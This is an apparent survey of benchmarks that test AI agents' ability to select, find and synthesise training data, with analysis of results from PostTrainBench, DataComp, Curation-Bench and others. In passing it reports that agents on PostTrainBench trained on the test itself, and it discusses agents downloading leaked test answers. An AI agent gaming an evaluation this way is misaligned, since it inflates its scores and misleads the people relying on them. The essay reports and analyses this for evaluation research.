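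Messick named two major threats to construct validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that ability affects the score. This can make a test too hard, as when weak readers fail a history exam because of its difficult language despite knowing the history, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage used in a reading exam. Every test has both problems to some extent.

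If a benchmark is meant to measure machine-learning research as a whole, the obvious problem with supplied datasets is underrepresentation. An agent that never meets a mismatch like the one at the children's clinic can't show whether it would notice it and look for better data.

Irrelevant factors can also affect scores on supplied datasets. For example, an agent may have read about a Kaggle contest during its training. Chan and colleagues measured how predictable each contest's page and its most popular discussion posts were to GPT-4o, and found no link between this familiarity and its scores. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, the share of attempts that won medals barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is fairly reassuring about GPT-4o, but newer models may have read and remembered more, and Chan and colleagues don't claim that the results extend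 to them.

Irrelevant factors are a bigger worry when agents must find their own data, because their scores depend partly on what other people have put online. Agents on PostTrainBench used ready-made collections of function calls, which may partly explain why they do best on the function-calling test. There may be no such collection for sorting patients' questions by urgency, in which case an equally skilled agent would do worse on that task. If someone published one, later agents would score higher without being more skilled.

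Luck in the search also affects scores. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 30.8% with a standard deviation of 50.8 points. Three runs would produce these numbers if one reached about 89% and the other two stayed at the untrained models' 1.5%. Not all of this variation is luck. Rank and colleagues found that the agent had trained on the test itself for three of the four base models, and flagged runs get the untrained score. Some of the variation also reflects skill, because an agent that finds good data every time is better than one that finds it once in three attempts. On school mathematics, GPT-5.2 averaged 55.9% with a standard deviation of 3.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 41.0% with a standard deviation of 19.3.

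The most serious irrelevant factor is leaked answers. An agent that can download anything may download the test questions, knowingly or not. Its model then gets a high score that is almost no evidence of how well the agent judges data.

Help from another AI is harder to judge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats copying an AI's answer as an unusually powerful way to make a test easier for people for reasons unrelated to what the test measures. An agent on PostTrainBench is not allowed to have OpenAI's models write its training data, but it can download a public dataset that a stronger model wrote last year. Much of what the trained model learns would then come from the stronger model. However, people who train models do this too, and knowing which dataset to download is part of their job.

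Open-data benchmarks can also fail to measure how well an agent chooses data, the ability they seem designed to test. Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5 to about 30 on PostTrainBench to be fairly easy, because an agent could get there by teaching the base models to follow instructions and format their answers. Many ordinary instruction datasets would teach that, so a score below 30 is weak evidence that an agent can tell good data from mediocre data. The latest scores in *TrainExplorer* are above this range. OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2, and the new system reached 39.0 with GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold.

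### Control or coverage

The main argument for supplying the data is control. Every agent starts with the same files, and another team can repeat the test with them a year later. If one agent beats another, the reason can't be that it found a better dataset. Fixing the training as well as the data pool, a principle Kang and colleagues call data isolation, makes differences in the final model much easier to explain. Meng and colleagues object to end-to-end benchmarks because such benchmarks mix an agent's research decisions with its handling of training and evaluation systems.

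This fits the general advice on benchmark design in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. About 61% of the benchmarks set out to measure an ability made up of several smaller ones. The review recommends testing each part separately, along with any unrelated skill that could lower a score. For machine-learning agents, that would mean running the same agent once with the data supplied, once with the training fixed and once with neither.

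The argument for open data is that companies and governments want to know whether an agent can do the whole job. Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the test's purpose. Difficult language spoils a history exam meant to measure knowledge of history, but it belongs in one meant to predict who will succeed in a job that requires both history and reading. Likewise, a test of post-training has to include searching for data, though the search would be a distraction in a test of modelling skill. Someone who wants to know whether an agent could improve a model without human help may not care which of its skills was responsible.

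Scores from separate tests of choosing data and training also can't simply be added up to measure performance on the whole task, because the best data for one training method may not be the best for another. In the classifier example, the large helpline collection was useless with one hour of training and valuable with five. A data test with training fixed at one hour would penalise an agent for choosing that collection, even though it would be the right choice for an agent free to train longer.

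Open-data tests have broader coverage but fewer and longer tasks. Messick described the same trade-off in tests of practical work, where examining one complex task in depth leaves less time to sample others. PostTrainBench has only seven tests, so its results are weaker evidence of how an agent would do on an unusual task with little public data.

Benchmarks that supply the data seem better for finding out why one agent beats another, while those that require the agent to find data seem better for finding out whether it can do the job at all. Using either score for the other purpose requires an assumption about how skill at finding data combines with skill at modelling, and there is little evidence for any such assumption.

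Agreement between two benchmarks also wouldn't show that they measure the same ability. Desai and colleagues found that tests with a similar format sometimes agreed more than tests of the same ability. Two sets of Kaggle contests may rank agents alike because both reward the same contest habits. A better check would run Kaggle-style and post-training tasks each with and without supplied data. If data skill is a distinct ability, the two versions without supplied data should agree with each other in ways that the versions with it don't.

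### Why the reference points differ

MLE-bench and PostTrainBench both compare agents with something people have made, but the comparisons mean different things. A bronze medal on MLE-bench marks a level that human teams reached with nearly the same data. The agent and the teams were solving almost the same problem, though their time and tools differed, so beating the medal line means improving a while D₀ stays roughly the same.

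PostTrainBench's reference score comes from official assistants, whose makers chose their own data and trained them for general use rather than for one test. According to Rank and colleagues, this kind of training takes thousands of GPU hours, while the agent gets ten. The extra computing power makes the reference too demanding as a standard for agents, but the broader aim makes it too lenient. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies from test to test.

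Results vary widely between tests. In one of Rank and colleagues' runs, an agent trained SmolLM3 to 91% on function calling, compared with 84% for the official version. The four base models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol now average 94% on this test, against 85% for the official assistants. On the AIME mathematics problems, they average 7.5%, against 29% for the official assistants. Function calling rewards narrow practice with a fixed format, so a model trained specifically for it can easily outscore the official assistant. Competition mathematics seems to need much more training than an agent can fit into ten hours, or at least better methods than agents have found so far.

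The score of 39.0 on PostTrainBench closes about 72% of the gap between the untrained models and the official assistants, while the best MLE-bench entries without admitted leakage won medals in 61.3% of attempts. These numbers do not show that agents are better at post-training than at Kaggle contests, or that they find data almost as well as people do. A human baseline for open data would require people to do the same task and find their own data within similar limits on time and computing power.

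## Human competitions with closed and open data tracks

For years, several research competitions have set a single task and split the entries into a closed track, where everyone trains on the same data, and an open track, where teams may bring their own. The entrants are human teams with weeks or months to work, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. Still, they give some idea of how much the freedom to choose data helps, and whether the same methods win in both tracks.

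### Translation

WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, separates constrained from unconstrained systems. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), a constrained system may use only public data and models, may have at most 20 billion parameters, and must have openly released weights. Every other system is unconstrained, including commercial ones whose makers keep their training data secret.

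An unconstrained system can therefore win just because it is bigger, and it may not use any new data. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) entered the unconstrained track in all 23 translation directions. They had language models write and refine several translations of each passage, then had models vote on the best one. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) describes an earlier contest whose organisers scored both tracks in the same way but compared systems only within each track, which seems wise.

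Teams also choose their track, and a team that already owns a lot of data has more reason to choose the open one. In a contest on translating Covid-19 documents, six teams entered the constrained (closed) track for English to German and three entered the unconstrained (open) track, compared with eight and four for English to French. *Findings of the Covid-19 MLIA Machine Translation Task* (2022) reports that the best unconstrained German system was about 13 points ahead on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Part of this large lead may reflect which teams entered each track.

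The winning German system was built for WMT's news translation task and had not been trained on any Covid-19 documents. The organisers concluded that the Covid-19 texts were more like news than they had expected. A team that searched only for medical text would have missed the most useful data.

Outside data didn't always help. *Findings of the Third Workshop on Neural Generation and Translation* (2019) describes a contest on basketball reports in which one team's unconstrained system, which could use outside data, beat every constrained system at translation. It won because the team machine-translated existing English reports to create extra training pairs. But when the task was to write German reports from match statistics, a constrained team did about as well as the unconstrained one by making fuller use of the supplied data.

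### Speaker recognition

The US standards agency NIST runs a contest in which systems decide whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. In 2019 it had only an open condition, which let participants train on any data. Participants asked for a fixed condition, in which everyone trains on the same data, so that they could compare algorithms rather than datasets. NIST brought it back in 2021. In *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) say they kept the open condition to show what unlimited data could add.

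Fifteen teams took part. All had to enter the fixed condition, while the open one was optional. This design is better than WMT's because any team with an open result also has a fixed result to compare it with.

The open condition improved results only slightly, most visibly for two teams, even though a few teams had private collections, some with more than 200,000 speakers. NIST's baseline system used nearly 14,000 speakers from the fixed data. Most of the leading systems relied on the fixed data, and the best ones beat the baseline by more than 44%. Sadjadi and colleagues credit the progress largely to network design, training methods and artificially varied recordings. More data may therefore add little when the shared dataset is already large. The conditions also differed in which models they allowed, since the fixed condition banned speech models pretrained on other data.

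One team entered both conditions of another speaker-recognition contest with very similar systems, which allows a closer comparison. *BUT System Description to VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2019* (2019) gives error rates of 1.42% in the fixed condition and 1.26% in the open one. The team believes the extra training data explains this reduction of about a ninth.

### BabyLM

BabyLM is a contest in training language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) set out three tracks. The Strict and Strict-Small tracks supplied fixed collections of text, of about 100 million and 10 million words respectively. In the Loose track, teams could choose their own text, up to 100 million words, and add unlimited images, sound or other non-linguistic data.

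The best results came from Strict. Loose entries tended to score worse than Strict-Small entries, even though they could use ten times as many words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) suggests that current models are bad at learning from several kinds of input at once. The prizes may also have contributed, because the organisers judged Loose entries partly on novelty and potential impact, which gave teams less reason to choose the safest way to get a high score.

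For the second BabyLM Challenge, the organisers stopped requiring a fixed dataset in the two text-only tracks. Teams could build their own within the same word limits or use an updated version of the supplied one (*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, 2024).

### DataComp

In all these contests, teams could change their models as well as their data. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) instead fixes the model and the training, so entries differ only in their data. Teams build a training set for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The organisers' code trains a model on each set, and the model is then tested on 38 tasks, from recognising traffic signs to finding cancer in tissue samples.

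The competition has two tracks because people assemble large datasets in two ways, by filtering one source and by combining several. In the filtering track, a team receives a pool of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and submits a list of the pairs to keep. In the other track, Bring Your Own Data, a team may use any source that contains no test images. *DataComp-LM* (2024) repeats this design for language models, and Curation-Bench adapts it for agents.

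DataComp comes in four sizes. At each size, the number of examples a model sees in training equals the size of the pool, so collecting more data doesn't increase the amount of training. A team that keeps half the pool, for example, makes two passes over its data.

The organisers tried both tracks themselves, so their comparison isn't affected by different teams choosing different tracks. The table shows their best average over the 38 tests, on a 100-point scale.

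| Pairs in the pool | Filtering only | Outside data allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 17.3 | 20.5 | +3.2 |
| 128 million | 32.8 | 36.7 | +3.9 |
| 1.28 billion | 53.7 | 54.9 | +1.2 |
| 12.8 billion | 66.3 | 65.9 | −0.4 |

Outside data helped most when the pool was small. A good filter leaves only about four million pairs from the smallest pool, while CC12M, a single public dataset, offers ten million already cleaned pairs. The best filter leaves 1.4 billion pairs from the largest pool, so another hundred million make little difference. Slides for a talk also titled *DataComp* (Gadre, 2023) give a cleaner comparison, using the same filter with and without four outside sources. Adding those sources raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 63.1% to 65.6% with the second-largest pool but left it at 79.2% with the largest.

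The organisers did not clean the outside datasets any further, so a team that put more work into them might have gained more. Choosing datasets was also hard because a dataset's value depended on how long the model would train, as with the helpline questions in the medical example. With the smallest budget, CC12M alone gave the best result, and adding four other datasets lowered the score from 20.5 to 19.3. With ten times the budget, CC12M alone scored 27.2, third among the five datasets, and all five together scored 36.7. Repetition probably explains the change, since the larger budget meant about 13 passes over CC12M.

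*Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (Yokoo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes entries to both tracks by a team from the company LINE. In the filtering track with the smallest pool, the team scored 17.7, against 16.6 when they reran the organisers' best filter. This gain is doubtful because results for that filter vary by a full point, from 16.3 in the team's other table to 17.3 as reported by the organisers.

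With outside data allowed, the team went from 16.3 to 24.2, far beyond that uncertainty. The gain came in four steps:

| Change to the training set | Average score | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' filter, no outside data | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Rewrite poor captions and use a looser filter | 19.7 | 7.4 |
| Add part of CC12M | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| Add the training sets of eight of the tests | 23.5 | 7.4 |
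| Include the handwritten digits three times | 24.2 | 7.2 |

More than half of the improvement came from the tests' own training sets. The rules allow this, and the test images are excluded, so it isn't contamination. But it is closer to preparing for these particular tests than to finding generally better data, and ImageNet accuracy fell while the average rose. Repeating the digits raised accuracy on the digit test from 43% to 75%. That adds 0.84 points to the average over 38 tests, which is more than the whole gain from that step, so the other 37 tests must have become slightly worse overall.

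Caption rewriting, which needed no outside images, added 3.4 points together with the looser filter. The filtering track doesn't allow rewriting because an entry there is a list of pairs. The team used BLIP-2 to choose pairs in the filtering track. In the open track, it used BLIP-2 to write captions and an older version of CLIP to choose pairs.

### Outside data inside a closed track

DataComp's filtering track is only partly closed. Its rules limit which examples can go into the training set, but teams may use other data to decide which ones to keep. The organisers' best filters relied on such data indirectly, through a CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs it never released.

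In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) took this much further. They trained a filter on 357 million image-caption pairs from outside DataComp, with captions that people had checked, and used it to select from the DataComp pools. Their selections from the three larger pools scored 37.3, 56.0 and 66.9, better than the organisers' best results in either track. In the medical example, this would be like using a hospital's private records to decide which of 600,000 forum questions to train on.

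Fang and colleagues also tested whether the 357 million pairs would have been more useful as training data. When they added the pairs to a set chosen by OpenAI's filter, the model scored 65.4. Using the pairs only to train a better filter gave 66.9, and doing both gave 67.0, so nearly all the benefit came from better selection. A private collection can give a team an advantage in a closed track even if none of its examples appear in the team's training set.

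A model's score on ordinary tests was a poor guide to how well it filtered data. Fang and colleagues found that a model with ImageNet accuracy 30% lower than that of OpenAI's CLIP models could filter just as well. Clean training data mattered much more, and even a small share of unfiltered web data made a filter much worse. Yokoo and colleagues likewise found little connection between a model's test scores and its value as a filter. Both results concern image models rather than the people or agents who build them, but in these cases being better at a task did not mean being better at choosing data for it.

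### The first AI Mathematical Olympiad prize

The first AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize, held on Kaggle, asked entrants for a model that could solve competition mathematics problems. It supplied almost no training data, so most of it had to come from elsewhere. NuminaMath won in July 2024, solving 29 of the 50 test problems. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), all the top contestants started from the same base model, DeepSeekMath-Base 7B. The base model therefore can't explain why NuminaMath beat its closest rivals, but differences in data, training or how the teams ran their models could.

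The winners built two training sets. The larger has about 860,000 problems with step-by-step solutions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the set's sources, which include Chinese school exercises, olympiad problems, an online mathematics forum and existing datasets. The winners also generated many new problems from the ones they had collected. The smaller set has about 72,000 problems whose solutions mix written reasoning with short Python programs. The winners trained the model on the larger set first, then on the smaller one to teach it to do its calculations in Python.

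Much of this was the kind of data work an open-data benchmark requires, but the winners had help that PostTrainBench restricts. OpenAI's GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one they were training, wrote the solutions in the smaller set. The winners also followed earlier researchers' published method for collecting such solutions.

Later teams could start from the two finished NuminaMath datasets. *End-to-End Bangla AI for Solving Math Olympiad Problem Benchmark* (2025) describes an entry to a Kaggle contest on olympiad problems in Bangla, for which the Bangladesh Math Olympiad supplied 209 problems with numerical answers. The entrants used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate both datasets into Bangla and trained on the translations.

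## Tests that fix the training and score only the data work

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test agents using a fixed model and training recipe, an idea borrowed from DataComp. The agent chooses, finds or writes the training examples, and the researchers' code trains the model on them.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from 665,000

In Curation-Bench, by Kang and colleagues, the agent chooses only which 10,000 of 665,000 image-and-text examples to use for training. Fixed code then trains LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and averages its scores on eight tests. The agent sees the results, changes its selection rule and tries again, for ten attempts in all. An automatic check rejects any selection that overlaps with the test questions.

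| Training data | Average score | Share of the full-data gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS, a published method | 33.6 | 58% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |
| 100,000 random examples | 33.7 | 59% |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 | 100% |

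An agent's score is the best of its ten attempts, so it should be compared with the best of ten random selections. That cuts Claude Code's lead from 1.8 points to 1.2, which is still probably too much to be luck, since random selections have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Training on the 10,000 examples it chose worked about as well as training on 100,000 random ones. The other three agents scored between 32.8 and 33.3.

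LESS runs a training job to estimate how much each example would help on the tests. It uses about as much computing power as ten attempts by the agent and gets about the same results. So an agent with no special instructions can match a good data-selection method designed by people. But neither does nearly as well as training on the full dataset. Perhaps 10,000 examples are too few to match all 665,000, or perhaps nobody has found the right 10,000.

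Claude Code also scored 16.6 on DataComp's smallest filtering pool. Kang and colleagues got 14.7 when they reran the organisers' best filter, though the organisers had reported 17.3 for it.

### Why agents keep adjusting the mix

The pool combines several older image datasets. In a session that Kang and colleagues report in full, Claude Code first selected similar numbers of examples from each source, plus extra images containing text, and scored 33.06. Nearly all its later attempts changed the proportions. With 2,500 examples from one source and 1,875 from each of four others, it reached 33.63. Two more adjustments raised the score to 33.70, then 33.74. The agent kept each change because the score had risen, although gains that small can't be told apart from luck.

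*AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit in a different agent. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, worked with a fixed pool of instructions and answers and a fixed training script. It submitted 33 rounds and changed the proportions of the categories in every one. Its notes contain 22 different expressions for this, including "reweight" and "concentrate". It never repaired bad examples, replaced answers or wrote new examples, although it was free to do so. The ninth round was the best.

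An agent can change a proportion by editing a few numbers in a script, and doing so keeps most of what already worked. Kang and colleagues call this rational over a short horizon. Suppose the agent building the medical classifier gets better results with 60% helpline questions than with 50%. Trying 65% takes a minute, while checking the helpline's labels for errors could take hours and turn up nothing. But if the labels are wrong, changing the proportion won't correct them.

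Kang and colleagues tried four kinds of extra instruction to get Claude Code out of this habit:

| Instruction | Attempts using a new kind of method | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| A list of possible strategies | 43% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 38% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Must state a hypothesis and cite evidence | 34% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
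| Must adapt a published method each time | 67% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Telling the agent about other methods changed its plans more than its scores. It would propose a sophisticated idea and then carry out a much simpler version of it, such as a new quota or a length limit. Requiring it to justify each step with evidence lowered its scores.

When the agent had to adapt a published method, several attempts failed before one session produced the best result, 34.9. That session's rule picked examples on which the model's error was large, then discarded those with the largest errors because they were likely to be incoherent. This partly solves the problem of the misclassified patient's question, which may be a rare emergency or may just have a wrong label. The 10,000 examples the rule chose beat 100,000 chosen by either of two published methods, which scored 34.1 and 34.5.

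The requirement clearly changed what the agent tried, but the evidence that it usually helps is weak. The three sessions with the requirement had a standard deviation of 0.8, and their mean was only 0.3 above the mean without extra instructions. The model that ran the agent, Claude Opus 4.7, also decided which attempts counted as new.

He and colleagues instead added four agents that each studied the latest results from one angle, such as the model's wrong answers or the history of earlier rounds, and proposed one change. Repairing examples and replacing answers then made up 55% of the changes. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the best score in 30 rounds was 67.1, compared with 60.6 for a single agent. Another agent, which wrote examples of skills missing from the pool, added 3.4 points in a separate comparison. These gains are larger than those from new instructions in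 Curation-Bench, but each comparison seems to rest on one run per system.

### Choosing data without seeing any results

An agent with ten attempts can find good data by trial and error without understanding why it is good. *DataSense-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can recognise good data before any training. Agents had four hours to pick five separate groups of examples and rank them by how good a model each would produce. They could study the data and run the model, Qwen3-4B, but couldn't train it. The examples were records of an AI agent using software tools or working in a terminal.

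The agents chose only slightly better than chance. On the tool-use test, random groups produced models that scored 34.8% on average, and the groups that agents ranked first produced models that scored 35.1% to 36.5%. On the terminal test, the scores were 11.6% for random groups and 11.0% to 12.5% for the agents' first choices. Two of the ten agents did worse than random selection.

They were no better at ranking their own groups. An agent would pick the best of its five groups 20% of the time by guessing. Agents picked it in 7 of 18 tool-use runs (39%) and in 6 of 30 terminal runs (20%, the same as guessing). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right in all three of its tool-use runs but in only one of its three terminal runs.

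The agents saw much the same evidence and drew opposite conclusions. In one terminal run, DeepSeek V4 Pro favoured examples where Qwen3-4B's error was high, because the model had more to learn from them. Kimi K3 favoured examples with low error, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored examples at both extremes lower. All three rules are defensible, and an agent cannot tell which one suits the model without a training run.

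Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents produce convincing analyses of data but don't reliably judge its value. That seems right, but ranking the groups may also be nearly impossible. If five groups of 1,000 decent examples all produce almost the same model, their order is mostly chance, and even an excellent judge of data would rank them badly.

### Building a training set from seed examples

In RSIBench-Data, Meng and colleagues give agents seed examples and public seed repositories but no finished training set. Each agent has 16 hours and a $500 training budget to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on one of six tests. Three involve fixing bugs in real software, and the others cover terminal work, graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the untrained model and by the model each agent submitted.

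| Test | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 53 | 33 |

Most agents improved the model, sometimes by a lot, but four of the 24 submitted models were worse than the untrained one. No agent was best on every test. The exact ranking on each test means little, because Meng and colleagues ran each combination once and most of the tests have about 100 tasks. A score near 40% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points. Sonnet 5 chose a model that had scored 64% on the science questions, but that model scored 52% when Meng and colleagues retested it on the same questions.

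On learning from feedback, Meng and colleagues report that a later attempt beat the first valid one in 14 of the 24 runs (58.33%). Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower one. They conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't improve consistently.

Neither figure is strong evidence about learning. By definition, no attempt after the peak can beat it, so a search that continues can only tie it or end lower. The 78.26% means only that 18 searches ended lower and five tied.

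The 58.33% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an agent learned nothing, so that its n attempts were n draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, the first would be the best with probability 1/n, and a later attempt would beat it with probability 1 − 1/n. The runs had between two and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so half of them had at least five. The average probability is then at least

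(0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 65%

Agents that learned nothing would therefore beat their first attempt about as often as these agents did. Ties would lower the 65% somewhat, and with 24 runs the difference from 58% could easily be chance. The 58% is not evidence of learning across the runs as a whole.

Some individual runs are more encouraging. On AIME, Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 15% in its first eight valid attempts, then 55% on the ninth and 56% on the tenth. That jump is too large to be luck. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 3% to 9% as it added examples of checking and submitting finished work. Made-up endings lowered the score, while endings from real successful submissions raised it. However, each change in score amounted to only one or two tasks.

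RSIBench-Data doesn't completely isolate each agent's data work, partly because agents can also change some training settings. The agents decide what the data should contain and how to check it, but Claude Opus 4.8 writes much of the text for all of them, including the worked solutions and tool-use records. This makes the comparison fairer to agents that write badly, but it also hides how well each agent writes.

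Many choices still remain, including which turns in each record to train on. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a model trained on only the final action in each record scored 39%, while one trained on every turn scored 8%. Some training settings also changed, so the choice of turns may not explain the whole gap.

Meng and colleagues also had an agent running Kimi K2.6 try to improve the same model's score on SWE-bench Pro. The unmodified model solved 33% of the tasks, and every trained version did worse. The best one scored 22%. The agent had trained it for a single step on one tiny example, which should have barely changed the model, so bad training data probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Chance may account for part of it, or the trained versions may have run under slightly different conditions.

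### Finding datasets and training on them

Agents in these tests begin with a pool or a few seeds, whereas an agent on the open web must first find data. *From Intent to Improvement* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents HuDS-Bench, a set of 200 requests for datasets on Hugging Face, where more than 900,000 are available. Chen and colleagues collected the top 20 results from 15 search systems and had a language model make 24,908 judgments, grading each result as irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant. A person agreed with the model's grade on 84% of a sample of 2,490.

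Some requests, such as one for datasets used to train a model called PicoLM-0.5M, can't be answered by matching words. Ordinary text search returned benchmarks with similar names. The right datasets' descriptions don't include the name PicoLM, so a system can find them only by following links from the model to its training data. AgenticDS, which Chen and colleagues designed, plans several searches, follows such links and then has a language model check each candidate against the request.

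For each of five of the systems, Chen and colleagues then took up to 2,000 examples from each of its top five datasets and trained three small models on them, using one request each for mathematics, programming and medicine. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant datasets are near the top of the first ten results. AgenticDS and both coding agents ran on the model GLM-5.2.

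| Search system | Ranking score | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search or training | – | 43.5 |
| Keywords plus text embeddings | 0.489 | 49.8 |
| Keywords plus a reranking model | 0.492 | 48.0 |
| Codex | 0.514 | 48.3 |
| Claude Code | 0.517 | 49.3 |
| AgenticDS | 0.615 | 52.8 |

AgenticDS came first on both measures. Among the other four systems, the one with the lowest ranking score led to the best-trained models, but the four training results are too close to separate statistically. The coding agents' ranking advantage over simple search therefore brought no measurable gain in training.

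Relevant data can even lower scores. The datasets from the simplest system reduced the average score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 51.4% to 49.4%.

A relevance judgment compares a dataset with a request, but the dataset's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. The same mathematics datasets, found by AgenticDS, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by 25 points and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's by fewer than four. Olmo had already been trained to follow instructions and started at 56%, while Llama started below 8%, so Llama probably gained partly by learning to give answers in the expected form.

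Usefulness also depends on things that a description may leave out. A collection of 20,000 patients' questions sorted by urgency would match the request for the medical classifier perfectly, even if a third of the labels were wrong. Five highly relevant collections might be copies of each other. An agent has to open the files to notice either problem.

Chen and colleagues' results are weak evidence of this. When they hid sample rows from the part of AgenticDS that checks candidates, its ranking score fell by only 0.017, the smallest drop from any change they tried. Accuracy after training fell by 1.4 points, the second-largest drop, but the standard error was 1.15 points, so this could be noise.

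The training study covers only three requests and no training run was repeated, so AgenticDS's three-point lead is uncertain. AgenticDS may also have had some advantage in the ranking test, because Chen and colleagues built that test's requests from the same map of links that AgenticDS searches.

### Finding data or writing it

*DatasetResearch* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared searching for data with synthesising it. The researchers described 208 datasets without naming them and asked agents to find or produce something equivalent. In the search condition, GPT-4o looked for public datasets on Hugging Face, and the researchers used the first 1,000 examples of the first one they could download. In the synthesis condition, OpenAI's o3 wrote 500 examples. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each resulting dataset with the same settings and divided its score by the one it got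 when trained on the original dataset.

| Source of the training data | Tasks that need knowledge (%) | Tasks that need reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Search with GPT-4o mini | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Search with GPT-4o | 41.9 | 27.5 |
| Written by o3 from the description | 37.9 | 67.3 |
| Written by o3 from the description and one example | 39.0 | 72.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that searching for data is better for knowledge tasks and writing it is better for reasoning tasks. This makes sense, because a model can't write down facts it doesn't know but can produce any number of worked arguments. But searching leads by only three points over 51 knowledge tasks, which is much less convincing than writing's 45-point lead over 157 reasoning tasks.

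Even that lead doesn't show that writing examples is the better method, because o3 was a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o. The written examples also followed the requested format exactly, while public datasets needed converting. A fairer test would have the same model write examples and search for datasets, and let it clean up the datasets it found.

Li and colleagues also tested systems that search the web at length before answering, using the 20 tasks on which GPT-4o's search did worst. The best system reached 22%, while data written by o3 scored close to 50%. Choosing the tasks this way was bound to make searching look bad in the comparison. The models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably be better at both finding and writing data.

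A dataset's description can also be a poor guide to how well it works for training. When o3 compared the datasets the two search models found with the originals, it gave them similar average scores, 5.7 and 5.5 out of 10. But on knowledge tasks, training on the datasets GPT-4o found led to a score of 41.9%, compared with 12.1% for those GPT-4o mini found.

An agent can also write data from material it receives. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for turning the same textbooks and other source texts into questions and answers. The researchers train models on this new data together with Dolly-15k, a general set of instructions and answers. Adding the new data often made the models worse than training on Dolly-15k alone. In the best case, an agent with detailed instructions for extracting and checking questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's finance score by nearly 20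 points. Since every method had the same sources, good sources are not enough on their own.

Kang and colleagues found that the model used to rewrite examples also affects the score. In an extra experiment, Claude Code chose examples and had a smaller model rewrite them. After ten attempts, its best score was 34.1 with Qwen3.5-9B as the rewriter and 32.8 with Gemma3-4B. The agent was the same in both cases, so a weak rewriter can make a capable agent look poor at synthesis.

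### Scoring a new task without training on it

Training runs are expensive, and each gives one score for the whole dataset without showing which examples helped. Companies that sell training data usually check each item before delivery instead. AutoDataBench, from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies this kind of check to agents.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the target model, first attempts 24 existing tasks six times each. The tasks cover terminal work, science and office work across several programs. An agent then reads the record of one task and writes a new task that exposes the same weaknesses, and a program that checks the answer. One such weakness is trusting the newer of two conflicting documents without checking which is meant to replace the other.

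The score multiplies three numbers:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has a serious defect, for example if it leaks the answer or only changes the names in the old task, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. This excludes tasks that the model always solves, which teach it nothing, and tasks that it never solves, which give it no successful attempts to learn from.

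For quality, another model has listed N weaknesses from the original record, without showing the list to the agent. Claude Opus 5 then judges how many of them the new task tests:

quality = min(1, weaknesses tested / ⌈0.6N⌉)

When the list has five weaknesses, a task that tests three of them earns full marks. Luo and colleagues don't require all five because, in an early run, every task that covered the whole list was a copy of the original.

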